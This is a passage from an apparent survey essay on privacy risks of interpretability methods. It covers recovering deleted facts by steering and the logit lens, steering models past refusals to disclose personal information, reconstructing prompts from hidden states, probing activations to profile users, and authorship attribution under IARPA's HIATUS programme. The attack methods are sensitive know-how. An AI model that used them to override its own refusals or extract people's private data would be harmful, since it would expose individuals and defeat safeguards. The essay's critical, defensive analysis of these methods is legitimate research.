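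Some of the hits may be luck. Twenty guesses can cover many of the likely answers when the question asks for a country or a language, and a Finnish name in the question already suggests Finland. Running the same attack on a model that had never learned the facts would show how many hits to discount, but the main experiments do not include this test. With a single guess, the attacker still succeeded 18% of the time on the model in the first row, which is harder to attribute to chance.

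The best defence flattened the word predictions in the middle layers as well as at the output. With ROME, it cut the success rate of attacks on the middle layers to between 2% and 3%, while rephrasing still worked 28% of the time on CounterFact. An attacker facing that model would succeed more often by rephrasing the question than by using the interpretability tool. With MEMIT, attacks on the middle layers still worked nearly 40% of the time. Training on rephrased questions did not help against new rephrasings.

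The researchers had the answers to check against, so they could confirm that the recovered facts were true. These were facts anyone can find in an encyclopaedia. The experiment shows that editing fails to delete facts, but not how often the same attack would recover a phone number that appeared on one web page.

### Steering a model back to Harry Potter

Seyitoğlu, Kuvshinov and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Unlearned Information from LLMs with Activation Steering*, tried to recover information that models had been trained to forget. They mainly tested a version of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model, that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books. They compared the model's activations on a question about Harry Potter with its activations on the same question after replacing the names that identified the subject. The difference gave them a direction for the forgotten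 subject, and they steered the model along it.

They asked 62 questions, sampled 2,000 answers to each, and took the most frequent word as the model's answer. They then measured how well a word's frequency separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The original model scored 0.98. The model from which the information had supposedly been deleted scored 0.75 without steering, so someone could already recover much of it by asking repeatedly. Steering raised the score to 0.92, closing about three-quarters of the gap with the original model.

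The method failed on narrower facts. The researchers trained another model to forget two authors and asked it 40 questions about them. For almost every question, steering either didn't change how often the model gave the right answer or made it less frequent. On 20 single facts edited with ROME, steering weakened the false replacement but did not bring back the true answer. Seyitoğlu and colleagues suggest that a model can connect Harry Potter to his best friend in many ways, through the school, the plot and thousands of fan pages, but may have learned an author's birthplace from one sentence.

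This failure offers only limited reassurance for private individuals, because the study did not test anyone's real personal data. The abstract refers to "non-public individuals", but the two authors are invented and come from a benchmark called TOFU. Later work also suggests that the failure may be specific to this way of finding a direction. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes a steering method that builds a general "unlearning direction" from other authors and subtracts it. The method recovered a substantial amount of forgotten information, more in Google's Gemma than in Alibaba's Qwen. These results are a worst case, because they assume that the attacker has found the ideal steering strength.

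### Questions about public figures

Nakka, Jiang and colleagues at Huawei's Munich research centre studied models that refuse to answer, from which nobody had tried to delete anything, in *PII Jailbreaking in LLMs via Activation Steering Reveals Personal Information Leakage* (2025). They listed 863 public figures whose sexual orientation was publicly known and asked seven open-weight models about each one in a single plain sentence. Depending on the model, they got an answer for between 1.5% and 84% of the people.

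They then trained probes on the activations of three of the models to predict whether the model would answer or refuse, and used the probes' weights to steer the model towards answering. They tested steering only on people for whom the plain question had failed.

| Model | People tested | Steering produced an answer | Another model judged an answer true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 769 | 628 (82%) | 505 (66%) |
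| Qwen 2.5 7B | 301 | 289 (96%) | 260 (86%) |
| GLM-4 9B | 264 | 212 (80%) | 146 (55%) |

The percentages are shares of everyone tested. A person counts as exposed if the model gave an answer in at least one of 66 steering settings, and the answer counts as true if it was correct in at least one. The truth figures are therefore weak evidence that the models had memorised anything, because the question has only a few likely answers and a model that knew nothing about someone could easily give the right one at least once in 66 attempts. One of the printed successes, that a married male cricketer is heterosexual, would be easy to guess. Some responses also named people's partners, which is better evidence of memorisation.

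The researchers checked answers by hand only until they found ten true disclosures, and they do not say how many answers they read. So the "at least 80%" figure measures how often steering overcame the models' refusals, and the rate of accurate disclosure is uncertain.

The added harm is probably small. The study made 66 attempts with steering but asked the plain question only once, and it did not compare steering with 66 rephrasings or with common ways of getting around a refusal. An attacker could switch to the model that answered for 84% of people without any attack, or use a search engine, since the researchers had chosen people whose orientation was already public. For someone who has not come out, a confident wrong answer could do as much damage as a right one, but the study did not test such people.

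### Email addresses and phone numbers

Marchyok and colleagues came closest to extracting ordinary people's contact details. They trained three open models, with between 125 million and 8 billion parameters, on two collections of real emails. One contains over 500,000 messages from about 150 people at the energy company Enron, and became public after the investigation into the company's collapse. The other contains about 174,000 messages between members of the World Wide Web Consortium. Because the researchers had the emails, they could count how many of the addresses, phone numbers and names they extracted were real.

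The UniLeak method does not need the model's training data. The attacker has the model generate a lot of text, marks everything that looks like a personal detail, and searches for a direction that makes such details more likely. The marked details need not be genuine. The attacker then adds the direction at the start of each new text, which makes the model produce more personal details.

The researchers added steering to two existing attacks that work through prompts alone and generated 200,000 texts each time. Steering increased the number of genuine details extracted in 15 of 18 combinations of model, email collection and type of detail with the simpler attack, and in 12 of 18 with the stronger one. The largest gain was in names from the Enron emails, where the total rose from 38,411 to 51,810. Many gains were tiny, such as an increase from 716 email addresses to 729, and a few totals fell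 sharply, in one case from 3,840 addresses to 273.

This comparison is much fairer than the one in the Huawei study, but it still slightly favors steering. The attacker generates 200,000 texts to find the direction and another 200,000 while using it, whereas the ordinary attack generates only 200,000 in total. Running the ordinary attack twice might narrow the gap. However, steering did bring out many details that the other attacks missed.

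The output is also less useful to a criminal than one might expect from the totals. The attack cannot look up a particular person, and a real attacker would not have the emails needed to tell genuine details from invented ones. The models had just been trained on these emails, in most cases four times, and a model is less likely to memorise a phone number that appeared only once among trillions of words of training data.

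### What the researchers said about publishing

Patil and colleagues released their code. In their ethics statement, they hope that the methods will help protect people, warn that deletion may be fundamentally difficult, and leave the legal and moral consequences to later work. Nakka and colleagues admit that attackers could use their work to extract personal information, but argue that exposing what models have memorised helps protect the people concerned. Marchyok and colleagues write that they want to diagnose a weakness, not to provide "turnkey privacy exploitation tools". They print the algorithm but do not link to any code in the main text. Seyitoğlu and colleagues do not include an ethics statement or announce a code release.

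None of the four main texts mentions warning the models' developers before publication. A warning would have achieved little, because all the models were open-weight and nobody can recall the copies. The test data did more to limit the harm, because it consisted of encyclopaedic facts, a series of novels, invented authors and emails that had been public for years. The Huawei study is the most concerning of the four in this respect, because it replaces the names in its examples with letters but leaves in career details that would identify at least one person to many readers.

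### Checking that a model has forgotten

Regulators also need tests that recover deleted information. The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, which Seyitoğlu and colleagues cite as a reason for developing unlearning. One of the "attackers" in Patil and colleagues' study is the owner of the data. Someone who asks a company to delete her work address from a model is unlikely to be satisfied if the address still reliably appears among 20 candidates. Unless the weights are public, she cannot test the middle layers herself, so the company or an auditor has to do it for her.

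Existing tests rely mainly on outputs, whether through direct questions or membership inference. Lee, Kim and Jo propose a score for how deeply the forgetting goes. They use three models: the original, one that never saw the unwanted data, and the one that has supposedly forgotten it. While the original processes a question, they replace its activations at one layer with those of another model and measure how far the log-probability of the right answer falls. Activations from the model that never saw the data should cause a large drop. If activations from the unlearned model cause an equally large drop, the information is gone from that layer. Writing Δ for the drop at layer *l*, the score for one question is

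$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \min(\Delta_l^{\text{unlearned}},\, \Delta_l^{\text{never saw}})}{\sum_l \Delta_l^{\text{never saw}}}$$

The sum covers the layers that hold the fact, and a negative drop counts as zero. Suppose two layers hold the fact. Activations from the model that never saw the data cause drops of 2 and 4, and those from the unlearned model cause drops of 0.5 and 4. The score is 4.5 divided by 6, or 0.75, where 0 means the fact is intact and 1 means it is gone.

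The researchers compared the score with 19 others. On a scale where guessing gets 0.5, it scored 0.97 for accuracy in distinguishing models trained on the data from models trained without it. A score based on the logit lens reached 0.93, and a common measure of overlap with the original text reached 0.72. The comparison used invented authors and a model with a billion parameters. The bigger obstacle is that the score requires a model that never saw the data. A company that had such a model could deploy it and wouldn't need unlearning.

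Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, avoid this problem by turning Seyitoğlu and colleagues' attack into a test. They take the same differences between real and anonymised questions, but without steering the model. Across many questions, the differences point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if it does not. The test separated Harry Potter from invented authors in all ten models they tried.

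The test is less dependable after unlearning. Across five unlearning methods, greater scatter correlated with less recovery when the attacker put related examples in the prompt, but with more recovery when the attacker used steering. Both correlations were only around 0.5 in magnitude. Reverse training left the geometry of one Llama model almost unchanged, which suggests that the knowledge survived, yet it was also the only method that consistently reduced recovery by steering to near chance. An auditor could use the test to decide which models to examine further, but not to certify a deletion.

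The directions that increase leakage can also help reduce it. When Marchyok and colleagues subtracted them from GPT-Neo, the smallest model they tested, the number of names that the simpler attack recovered from the consortium's emails fell from 4,017 to 3,090. Training with differential privacy cut the number of email addresses recovered from 716 to 25, but it considerably reduced the quality of the model's text.

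### How far newer methods resist

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested recent unlearning methods by training a separate decoder on each layer's activations. They used part of the deleted material for training and the rest for testing. In one example, the deleted fact was the year of Elton John and David Furnish's stag party, 2005. Three unlearned models answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but a decoder recovered "2005" from a late layer of each. The attacker in this test starts with some of the deleted data, which an auditor is more likely to have than a stranger.

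Their own method, PARS, trains the model against such decoders to remove the information from its layers as well as its output. On the invented authors, it reduced leakage over 64 sampled answers by 82.7%. They also tested PARS on deleted news articles by briefly retraining models on a small part of the text, which often brings back the rest. Models treated with PARS then reproduced 61% less text word for word than models treated with an earlier method designed to resist this attack, but revealed only 19% less factual knowledge. They have released the code.

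Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *FALCON* that a method that pushes activations on the forbidden subject away from their usual directions showed stronger resistance. It cut one model's score on hazardous biology questions from 65.4% to 27.7%. Reading the middle layers with the logit lens recovered little, and an automated search for adversarial prompts raised the score to only 28.9%. The test used multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, not personal data. Reisizadeh and colleagues found that RMU, an older method that also scrambles activations, looked robust on multiple-choice tests but leaked heavily once a decoder could write free text. FALCON might do better, but its multiple-choice results don't show whether it would.

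Other results are less encouraging. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), an edit to a small model cut the probability of recalling a memorised text from 98% to less than 0.01%, but a probe still detected the trace of memorisation perfectly. Such a probe can show that something remains without revealing what it is.

People can recover some deleted facts without access to the model's internals. After a developer deletes the name of a woman's employer, the model may still give her office address and name the company in that building, which is enough to infer where she works. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that five unlearning methods were usually easier to defeat with multi-step questions than with direct ones. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) proposes deleting the supporting facts as well. Its method maps the chains of facts that lead to the deleted one, then removes enough links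 to break every chain while trying to preserve unrelated knowledge. In the example, the developer might have to delete the company's address, which is not the woman's personal data and may be something other users want.

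## Reading users from a model's activations

A language model receives private text when people ask it about their rashes, debts or divorces, whatever its training data contained. It computes activations for every word of these messages, and someone who obtains the activations might try to recover the words or profile the person who wrote them.

Reconstructing a user's message from activations is dangerous when someone has the activations but not the text. The company that runs the model already has the message, so it gains nothing by reconstructing it. But some systems split a model between two machines, so that a phone runs the first layers and sends only the activations to a server, which finishes the computation. Companies also cache activations so that the model doesn't have to reprocess a long conversation. A thief might copy the cache, or the company might delete the conversation but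 forget about the cache.

### Recovering the words

There used to be a fairly good reason to think that activations lose some of the text. Several operations inside a network can turn different inputs into the same output, much as rounding turns both 2.1 and 2.2 into 2. But Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. The theorem covers decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots. Write *r(s; θ)* for the hidden state at the last token of a prompt *s*, where a token is a word or word fragment, and θ_T for the model's parameters after *T* steps of training. Then, with probability one,

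$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

To see why, suppose a model has a single parameter θ, and turns the prompt "yes" into the number θ and "no" into θ². The two prompts produce the same number only if θ = θ², which means θ is 0 or 1. A developer who picks θ at random from all the numbers between −2 and 2 has zero chance of picking either value, although both are possible.

The same reasoning works for a real model with billions of parameters because its building blocks are smooth enough. For any two prompts, the difference between their hidden states is either zero for every setting of the parameters or zero only on a set with no volume, like a line drawn on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues ruled out the first possibility by constructing, for each pair, one setting where the hidden states differ. They then showed that training doesn't create collisions either,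 because a training step can stretch and bend the space of parameters but cannot squeeze a region that has volume onto a set that has none.

So "almost surely" refers to the random choice of the model's starting weights. Once the developer has drawn the weights, the guarantee covers every prompt up to the model's maximum length. It does not cover weights chosen by hand, such as weights that give two words identical numbers, and it does not strictly cover models with rounded weights or certain non-smooth components.

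The theorem also puts no lower limit on how much the hidden states differ. Two states that first diverge at the fiftieth decimal place count as different, but they would be identical in ordinary computer arithmetic. The researchers therefore measured the distances between hidden states for about 5 billion pairs of prompts and found none below their threshold of 0.000001. In Llama 3.1 8B, the closest pair were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Rounding the weights of three models to save memory, a common practice, produced no collisions.

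Only one prompt fits, but a ten-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁵ possible versions. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SipIt, avoids searching them all because the hidden state at each position depends only on the text up to that point. Someone who has the state for every position can therefore recover the tokens one at a time, in order. Under the theorem's assumptions, this recovers the exact prompt with probability one and takes at most one pass through the vocabulary per token, or 320,000 guesses for the ten-token prompt. In tests on a compressed version of Mistral 7B, which also has a 32,000-token vocabulary, the algorithm tried about 60 candidates per token.

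To use the algorithm, an attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. The theorem implies that the last state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) describes a decoder that works from a single hidden state, but it recovers the prompt's approximate meaning, not its exact words.

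With full access, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds. It also recovered every 10-token prompt in tests on compressed versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) independently checked the result on GPT-2 Small with ten-token prompts. Their own method, which takes longer to commit to each token, exactly recovered 73% of 100 prompts from web pages with standard settings and 96% with a longer search. In a quick configuration, it recovered only 35% of the web prompts and 10% of prompts from Wikipedia. SipIt's published code recovered all 100 web prompts and was at least 27 times faster, so their method's failures on those prompts came from its search and not from any loss of information in the activations.

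The method's errors were mostly in tokens that carry little meaning, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. These tokens lie close together in the model's internal representation, so a small inaccuracy is enough to make the method pick the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits lie further apart, and the method recovered them more reliably. If the method returns "my biopsy at a clinic in Leeds" when the user wrote "the clinic", the attempt counts as a failure, even though it still reveals the user's private information.

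The attacker can also use the stored hidden states to check whether the recovery has worked, which someone extracting phone numbers from a model's training data can't do. A wrong token produces a hidden state that doesn't match the stored one, and the mismatch grows with every token after it. By the end of a prompt, the total mismatch for failed recoveries was about ten billion times larger than for exact ones.

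Słowikowski and Majewski tested one small model and short English prompts, assumed that the attacker has the weights, and did not try any defences. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports recovering longer prompts, of up to 4,112 tokens, and its tests included medical conversations and attackers without full access to the model. After noise was added to the activations, the attack still recovered text with a similar meaning, even when the noise seriously degraded the model's answers.

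Nikolaou and colleagues' theory helps explain why noise is such a poor defence. Let Δ be the distance between the two most similar hidden states that any two candidate tokens could produce at a given position. SipIt still recovers the right token whenever the noise *e* satisfies

$$\|e\| < \Delta/2$$

The noise is guaranteed to hide something only if it is large enough to make different words look alike, but the rest of the model also has to distinguish those words.

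Caches are a slightly different target because they usually hold numbers calculated from the hidden states, not the states themselves. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) found that the most direct attack worked only on the first layer, and mainly on models with one attention design. Another attack, which compared guesses with the cache, was nearly 100% accurate when the attacker had extra knowledge about the model.

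An attacker can sometimes recover prompts without access to activations. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir and Finlayson (2025) used only the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next token. In the best case, they raised the rate of exact recovery from 17% to 60%. SipIt's rate was 100%, but the models and prompts were different, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure the added harm from exposing activations. Many services also show users only text, not probabilities. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) mentions another such attack, PromptPeek, in which an ordinary user reconstructs other people's prompts from the order in which a shared server handles requests.

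### Should activations have the same protection as text?

Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise". They argue that a company that stores or transmits them is handling the user's exact words, and should have the same data-protection duties as it would for the text. In 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued that a language model's parameters are not personal data, because training turns the original records into abstract mathematical representations. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that this argument covers training data, not the hidden states a model computes from a user's message.

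The claim is convincing for a company that has both the weights and a complete set of hidden states. If the company promises to delete a conversation but keeps the hidden states, it can still recover the conversation. Anyone can get the weights of an open-weight model, so a stolen file of its hidden states is about as bad as a stolen transcript.

Activations are harder to redact than text. A company can search its transcripts for card numbers and black them out, but activations it computed before doing so still contain the numbers, and an ordinary text search won't find them.

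The claim is weaker when an attacker lacks the weights or the full hidden states. SipIt needs the weights, so it won't work for a thief who steals only activations from a closed model, though the thief might try one of the less exact attacks. The theorem also doesn't cover summaries that a company might store instead of the full hidden states, such as their average over a conversation or a single score from a probe. A 500-word message can't be recovered from a score of 0.93, but the score could still be sensitive as information about the user if, for example, it estimates how likely she is to be depressed.

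Nikolaou and colleagues released their code and did not define a full model of an attacker. The release probably added little harm, because earlier work they cite, by Thomas and colleagues, had already recovered prompts from hidden states one token at a time, though more slowly and without a guarantee. Companies that had treated activations as anonymous numbers had good reason to want to know that prompts could be recovered from them.

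### Profiling the person

Someone who wants to learn a user's age or income doesn't need to recover the user's message if a probe can read that information directly from the model's activations. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built such probes to show users what a chatbot has inferred about them. Their probes covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in Llama 2 Chat 13B.

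The researchers could not find a suitable collection of conversations with users whose attributes were known, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 Chat generate 13,900 to train the probes. The instructions asked for conversations between an assistant and a user that reflected a given attribute of the user, such as gender. The researchers then added "I think the age of this user is" (or the equivalent for another attribute) to the end of each conversation, and trained the probes on the model's activations at that point. On conversations held back from training, the best probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

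When the researchers had GPT-4 infer the users' attributes from the conversations, it matched the intended age group only 88% of the time and could not reliably judge education unless the conversation mentioned it. The simple probes did much better than GPT-4, so they may have picked up habits of the model that wrote the conversations.

The dashboard, TalkTuner, displays the probes' predictions next to the chat, with a confidence level for each. Users can also override a prediction, and the system then steers the model towards the attribute they choose. In one disturbing example, the chatbot initially suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but claimed that there were no direct flights after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low.

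Nineteen people tried the dashboard. After six turns of conversation, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, and eight participants were surprised by what the system inferred or that it inferred anything. But the 78% is not good evidence that the probes can profile strangers. All 19 participants had a college degree or higher, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women, so guessing "adult, college-educated, female" for everyone would have been right at least 82% of the time. This comparison is slightly unfair, because that guess uses information about who was recruited that the probes didn't have. Averaged over all turns, the dashboard's guesses were also less accurate for women (59%) than for men (70%).

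Many participants liked the dashboard, and some used it to find bias. One woman got better answers after she set her gender to male. Seven participants were worried about privacy, and three of them thought companies might use the inferences for targeted advertising.

A company that wanted to do this would already have the conversations, so the added harm depends on how much the activations reveal beyond the text. Garg (2026) compared the two in *How High Is 0.6?*, using conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. Garg trained a simple classifier on short sequences of words and letters in the text. It had no access to the chatbot's activations and no other knowledge of language.

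| Attribute | Always guessing the most common group | Probe on activations | Wording only | Wording only, tested on another model's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% | not tested |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

The activations therefore gave an advantage of between −1 and 2 percentage points, and each probe's score is within the margin of error of the wording-only result. In this experiment, access to the activations added about zero harm for someone who already has the text.

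The last column shows the classifier's results when Garg trained it on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations by Llama 2 Chat. The drop suggests that some of the clues came from GPT-3.5's style rather than from the imagined user. The gender figure probably has another explanation, since a classifier trained and tested on Llama's conversations alone reached only 77%. Garg did not test the probes across models in this way, so their accuracy might drop less than the classifier's.

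Garg's result leaves open whether the model represents its user internally. The conversations were designed to reveal the attributes, so a high score on them is not evidence either way. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) make a similar criticism of the data in *Reading Between the Prompts* and use a more careful design. They trained probes only on introductions such as "Hello I am a 16-year-old", with a separate category for users who revealed nothing, and then ran them on conversations in which the user mentioned foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a particular group.

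All three models tested made assumptions based on these stereotypes, especially about gender and race. Sometimes the assumptions overrode what the user had said. In one example, a user says he is a man and talks about clothing design, and the model comes to treat him as a woman.

This is useful for a dashboard, because the man can see why he is getting odd recommendations. It makes the probe less useful for spying on him, because the probe shows the model's prejudice about him rather than who he is. But a company or police force that trusted the probe could still treat him according to the wrong profile.

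A probe is more useful to someone who has the activations but not the text. That person would otherwise have to guess, so on Chen and colleagues' data a probe would raise their accuracy on age from 25% to 98%. With the model's weights and a full set of hidden states, they could also recover the text and read it. Neither approach gives them the user's name, and linking an anonymous text to its author through writing style is a separate problem.

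### Probes on live traffic

Companies already run probes on their models' activations to catch users who are trying to misuse the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system in which a probe screens all traffic for harmful content, mainly to stop people getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe flags an exchange, a more powerful classifier examines it. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries. It adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the previous version, which had no probe. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was also deploying probes to manage the risk of people using Claude for cyberattacks.

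Similarly, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and they report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. Their best probes were about as accurate as a language model that reads the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing only the uncertain cases to the language model gave better results than using it for every prompt, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The probes performed poorly on very long prompts until the researchers redesigned them, and they did little to stop attackers who kept adapting their prompts to avoid detection.

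For this task, activations may reveal what the text does not. Anthropic found that its probe caught some things that the text classifier missed, and vice versa. Users can hide harmful intent behind code words, for example by having the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". A user's age, by contrast, was plain from the wording, at least in the synthetic conversations.

The engineering is the same whatever the probe looks for. *Undercurrent* (2026) presents software for running probes on live traffic, either in the background or during the conversation, where they can cut off an answer. The software comes with no trained probes, so the company that installs it supplies its own. A company could replace training examples of cyberattacks with examples of union organisers and leave everything else unchanged, though nobody has shown how well the resulting probe would work.

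A company can use a misuse detector to judge a request and keep no record of it after letting it through. Profiling means keeping a conclusion about a person, and surveillance means using that conclusion to decide whom to watch. Misuse detection can move toward profiling or surveillance if the company stores every score under the user's name or gives the scores to the police. Anthropic describes activations as normally "used, then discarded", but does not say in its announcement how long it keeps the probe's scores.

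No company or government is known to have used probes on activations to select people for surveillance. The known deployments are meant to detect misuse, and the only documented profiling of real users is Chen and colleagues' study, whose participants volunteered and were paid $30. This is limited reassurance, because users cannot tell which probes a company is running. The public would probably learn of such surveillance only from a leak, a lawsuit or the company itself.

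Probes could make surveillance cheaper. If it cost £1 million to have a language model check every message on a service, a probe like the one Google built could do it for less than £100. Searches that were occasional might then become permanent. But Garg's classifier is also cheap, because it only counts words and letter sequences, and it needs no access to the model. When users' wording reveals their age or income, a company can use that to sell advertising without any interpretability research.

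## Explainable authorship attribution and anonymous writers

A writer's style might reveal their name, even though a stolen message or a probe's guess at their age does not. Authorship attribution means working out who wrote a text by comparing it with texts by known authors. Forensic linguists do this for the courts. Whistleblowers, dissidents and abuse survivors who write anonymously have good reason not to want to be identified this way.

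The most accurate attribution software gives a score but doesn't explain it. In September 2022 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched the Human Interpretable Attribution of Text Using Underlying Structure (HIATUS) programme to develop software that does. Many harmful uses of interpretability tools are side effects of work meant for something else, but HIATUS set out both to identify writers and to hide their identities.

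### The HIATUS programme

The launch announcement, ODNI's *IARPA Kicks off Research Into Linguistic Fingerprint Technology* (2022), comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and sets three tasks:

- Identify authors in several languages from features such as word choice, phrasing and the way they organise information.
- Rewrite a text so that its style no longer points to its author.
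- Explain to a novice why a text seems to belong to a particular author, or why a revision will protect the author's privacy.

The first two tasks, attribution and privacy, have opposing aims. In IARPA's *HIATUS* (2022), the programme's manager, Timothy McKinnon, describes using competition between the two technologies to improve both. Each team's attribution system has to identify authors whom rival teams' privacy systems have tried to disguise, and is tested on documents that IARPA keeps hidden from all the teams.

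ODNI lists three uses: countering foreign influence campaigns, finding counterintelligence risks and protecting authors who would be in danger if identified. McKinnon also mentioned human trafficking in an interview published by Defense One (2022). *Experiments*, a web page of the US General Services Administration (GSA), adds online fraud and the needs of law enforcement. Some of these categories are broad. A counterintelligence risk, for example, could be a foreign spy or an official who talks to a newspaper.

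Six organisations lead the research: Charles River Analytics, Leidos, Raytheon BBN, SRI International, the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. Two national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Pacific Northwest, test the systems with a University of Maryland laboratory. One of the systems, Charles River Analytics' *AUTHOR*, analyses grammar as well as vocabulary, for example whether a writer uses the passive voice.

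According to IARPA (2025), the programme's English collections began with documents of at least 350 words, such as board game reviews, and ended with poems, album reviews and Wikipedia edit summaries of 20 to 100 words. The Maryland laboratory recruited people to write many of these documents. It scraped others from public websites and removed the names.

IARPA's *HIATUS* (2024) describes a 45-month programme that began in late 2022, so it was due to finish around the middle of 2026. In December 2025 the Maryland laboratory had still not collected its Arabic documents. According to GSA, IARPA offers the programme's software free to US agencies and their contractors, and has already given some of it to several agencies, which GSA does not name.

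### Style as a position in space

Attribution software turns each text into a list of numbers, which works like a set of coordinates. Texts with similar styles should end up close together. To compare two texts *a* and *b*, most systems use the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose the software measures only how often a writer uses the passive voice and commas, each relative to the average. An anonymous letter scores (2, −1), for many passives and few commas. One employee's emails score (3, −1) and another's score (1, 2). The letter's similarity is 0.99 to the first employee's emails and 0 to the second's, so the first employee looks like the author. But plenty of other people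 use many passives and few commas, and the comparison can't rule out anyone whose emails the investigator didn't collect.

Older systems measured named habits like these. Newer ones train a neural network to assign coordinates to each text, so that texts by the same author are close together and texts by different authors are far apart. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (Man, Pham and colleagues, 2026) used a training collection of 27.4 million documents by 1.3 million authors. The learned coordinates are more accurate, but no single coordinate measures a habit such as comma use.

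Attribution systems also tend to confuse style with subject. Man and colleagues give the example of a system that attributes a text to Arthur Conan Doyle because it is detective fiction. This kind of mistake could be serious for an anonymous writer. Someone who often posts about a chemical plant might be blamed for a colleague's leaked memo about it.

To separate style from content, Man and colleagues, whose work HIATUS partly funded, trained one part of their system on each. A third part predicted whether two texts shared an author or a topic and generated an explanation in English. On five HIATUS collections, the full system placed the right author among its top eight candidates 72.2% of the time. The figure was 66.0% without the third part, and 65.4% with a simpler classifier that gave no explanations in its place.

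Training a system to explain its answers may make it better at identifying people, even if nobody reads the explanations. The explanations may be unreliable, because the system learned from examples that another language model wrote for pairs of texts whose correct answer was already known. Man and colleagues did not test whether the explanations help anyone.

### What the explanations did for readers

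An analyst who gets just a score of 0.99 from attribution software can only accept or reject it. If the software also lists the writing habits behind the score, the analyst can look for them in the text, a forensic linguist can defend them in court, and a writer can change them.

In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024), Alshomary, Ri and colleagues tried to add such names to a system that works with learned coordinates. With HIATUS funding, they grouped authors whose coordinates were close together and used language models to describe the style of each group's texts. This produced 1,470 features, from "passive voice" to "mathematical equations". To explain a new text, their method finds the nearest groups and reports their typical features.

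The descriptions fit only loosely. Three people rated whether each feature applied nowhere in the text (1), somewhere (2) or often (3). Features from the nearest group averaged 2.41, while those from the least similar group, which should have been wrong, still averaged 2.10. A description like "style is persuasive" fits a lot of writing.

In a second study, four people read a text and decided which of three other texts was by the same author. On tasks where the software had chosen correctly, they averaged 57% accuracy without explanations and 77% with them. The software chose wrongly in a fifth of the tasks, and on those tasks the readers failed too, with or without explanations.

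That second result matters more for anyone who might face a false accusation. An investigator who always believed the software would have been right in 80% of the tasks. Readers with explanations scored slightly below 80% even on the tasks the software got right, so the explanations would have had to help by exposing the software's errors, and they exposed none. They did increase agreement among readers, from 0.03 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, but either good evidence or a persuasive story would have that effect. The study had only 40 tasks, so none of these numbers is precise.

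A later tool, *IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), lets users explore the evidence themselves. They see a map of authors, zoom in on a region, ask what its writers have in common and highlight the relevant passages. Three graduate students each judged whether the software had named the right author in ten cases, five with the older fixed explanations and five with IXAM. All three preferred IXAM, and they agreed more about which features mattered when using it, with an overlap of 38% compared with 3% for the fixed explanations.

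The students' average accuracy was 87% with either tool. The researchers put more weight on confidence. With IXAM, the students' average confidence fell from 4.9 out of 5 when the software was right to 3.2 when it was wrong, while with the fixed explanations it hardly changed. The students were rating confidence in their own verdict, not in the software, so the drop may not be a sign of healthy doubt. One student judged all five cases correctly with the fixed explanations and was fully confident about the software's errors, which is surely what one wants from an investigator. Each student also saw only two wrong predictions with each tool, and everyone used IXAM second, after some practice.

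### Evidence that always fits the verdict

IXAM's developers acknowledge that its explanations may not reflect how the software reached its answer. A separate process produces the explanations afterward by describing nearby writers. In *Residualized Similarity for Faithfully Explainable Authorship Verification*, Zeng, Alipoormolabashi and colleagues (2025) argue that this is inadequate for forensic work. They want features that contribute to the decision and that anyone can find in the text, which rules out matters of opinion such as "formality".

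Their method, also partly funded by HIATUS, starts with more than 600 countable grammatical features and calculates a similarity *s* from them. A neural network then predicts how far *s* is from the right answer and adds a correction *r*:

$$\text{final score} = s + r$$

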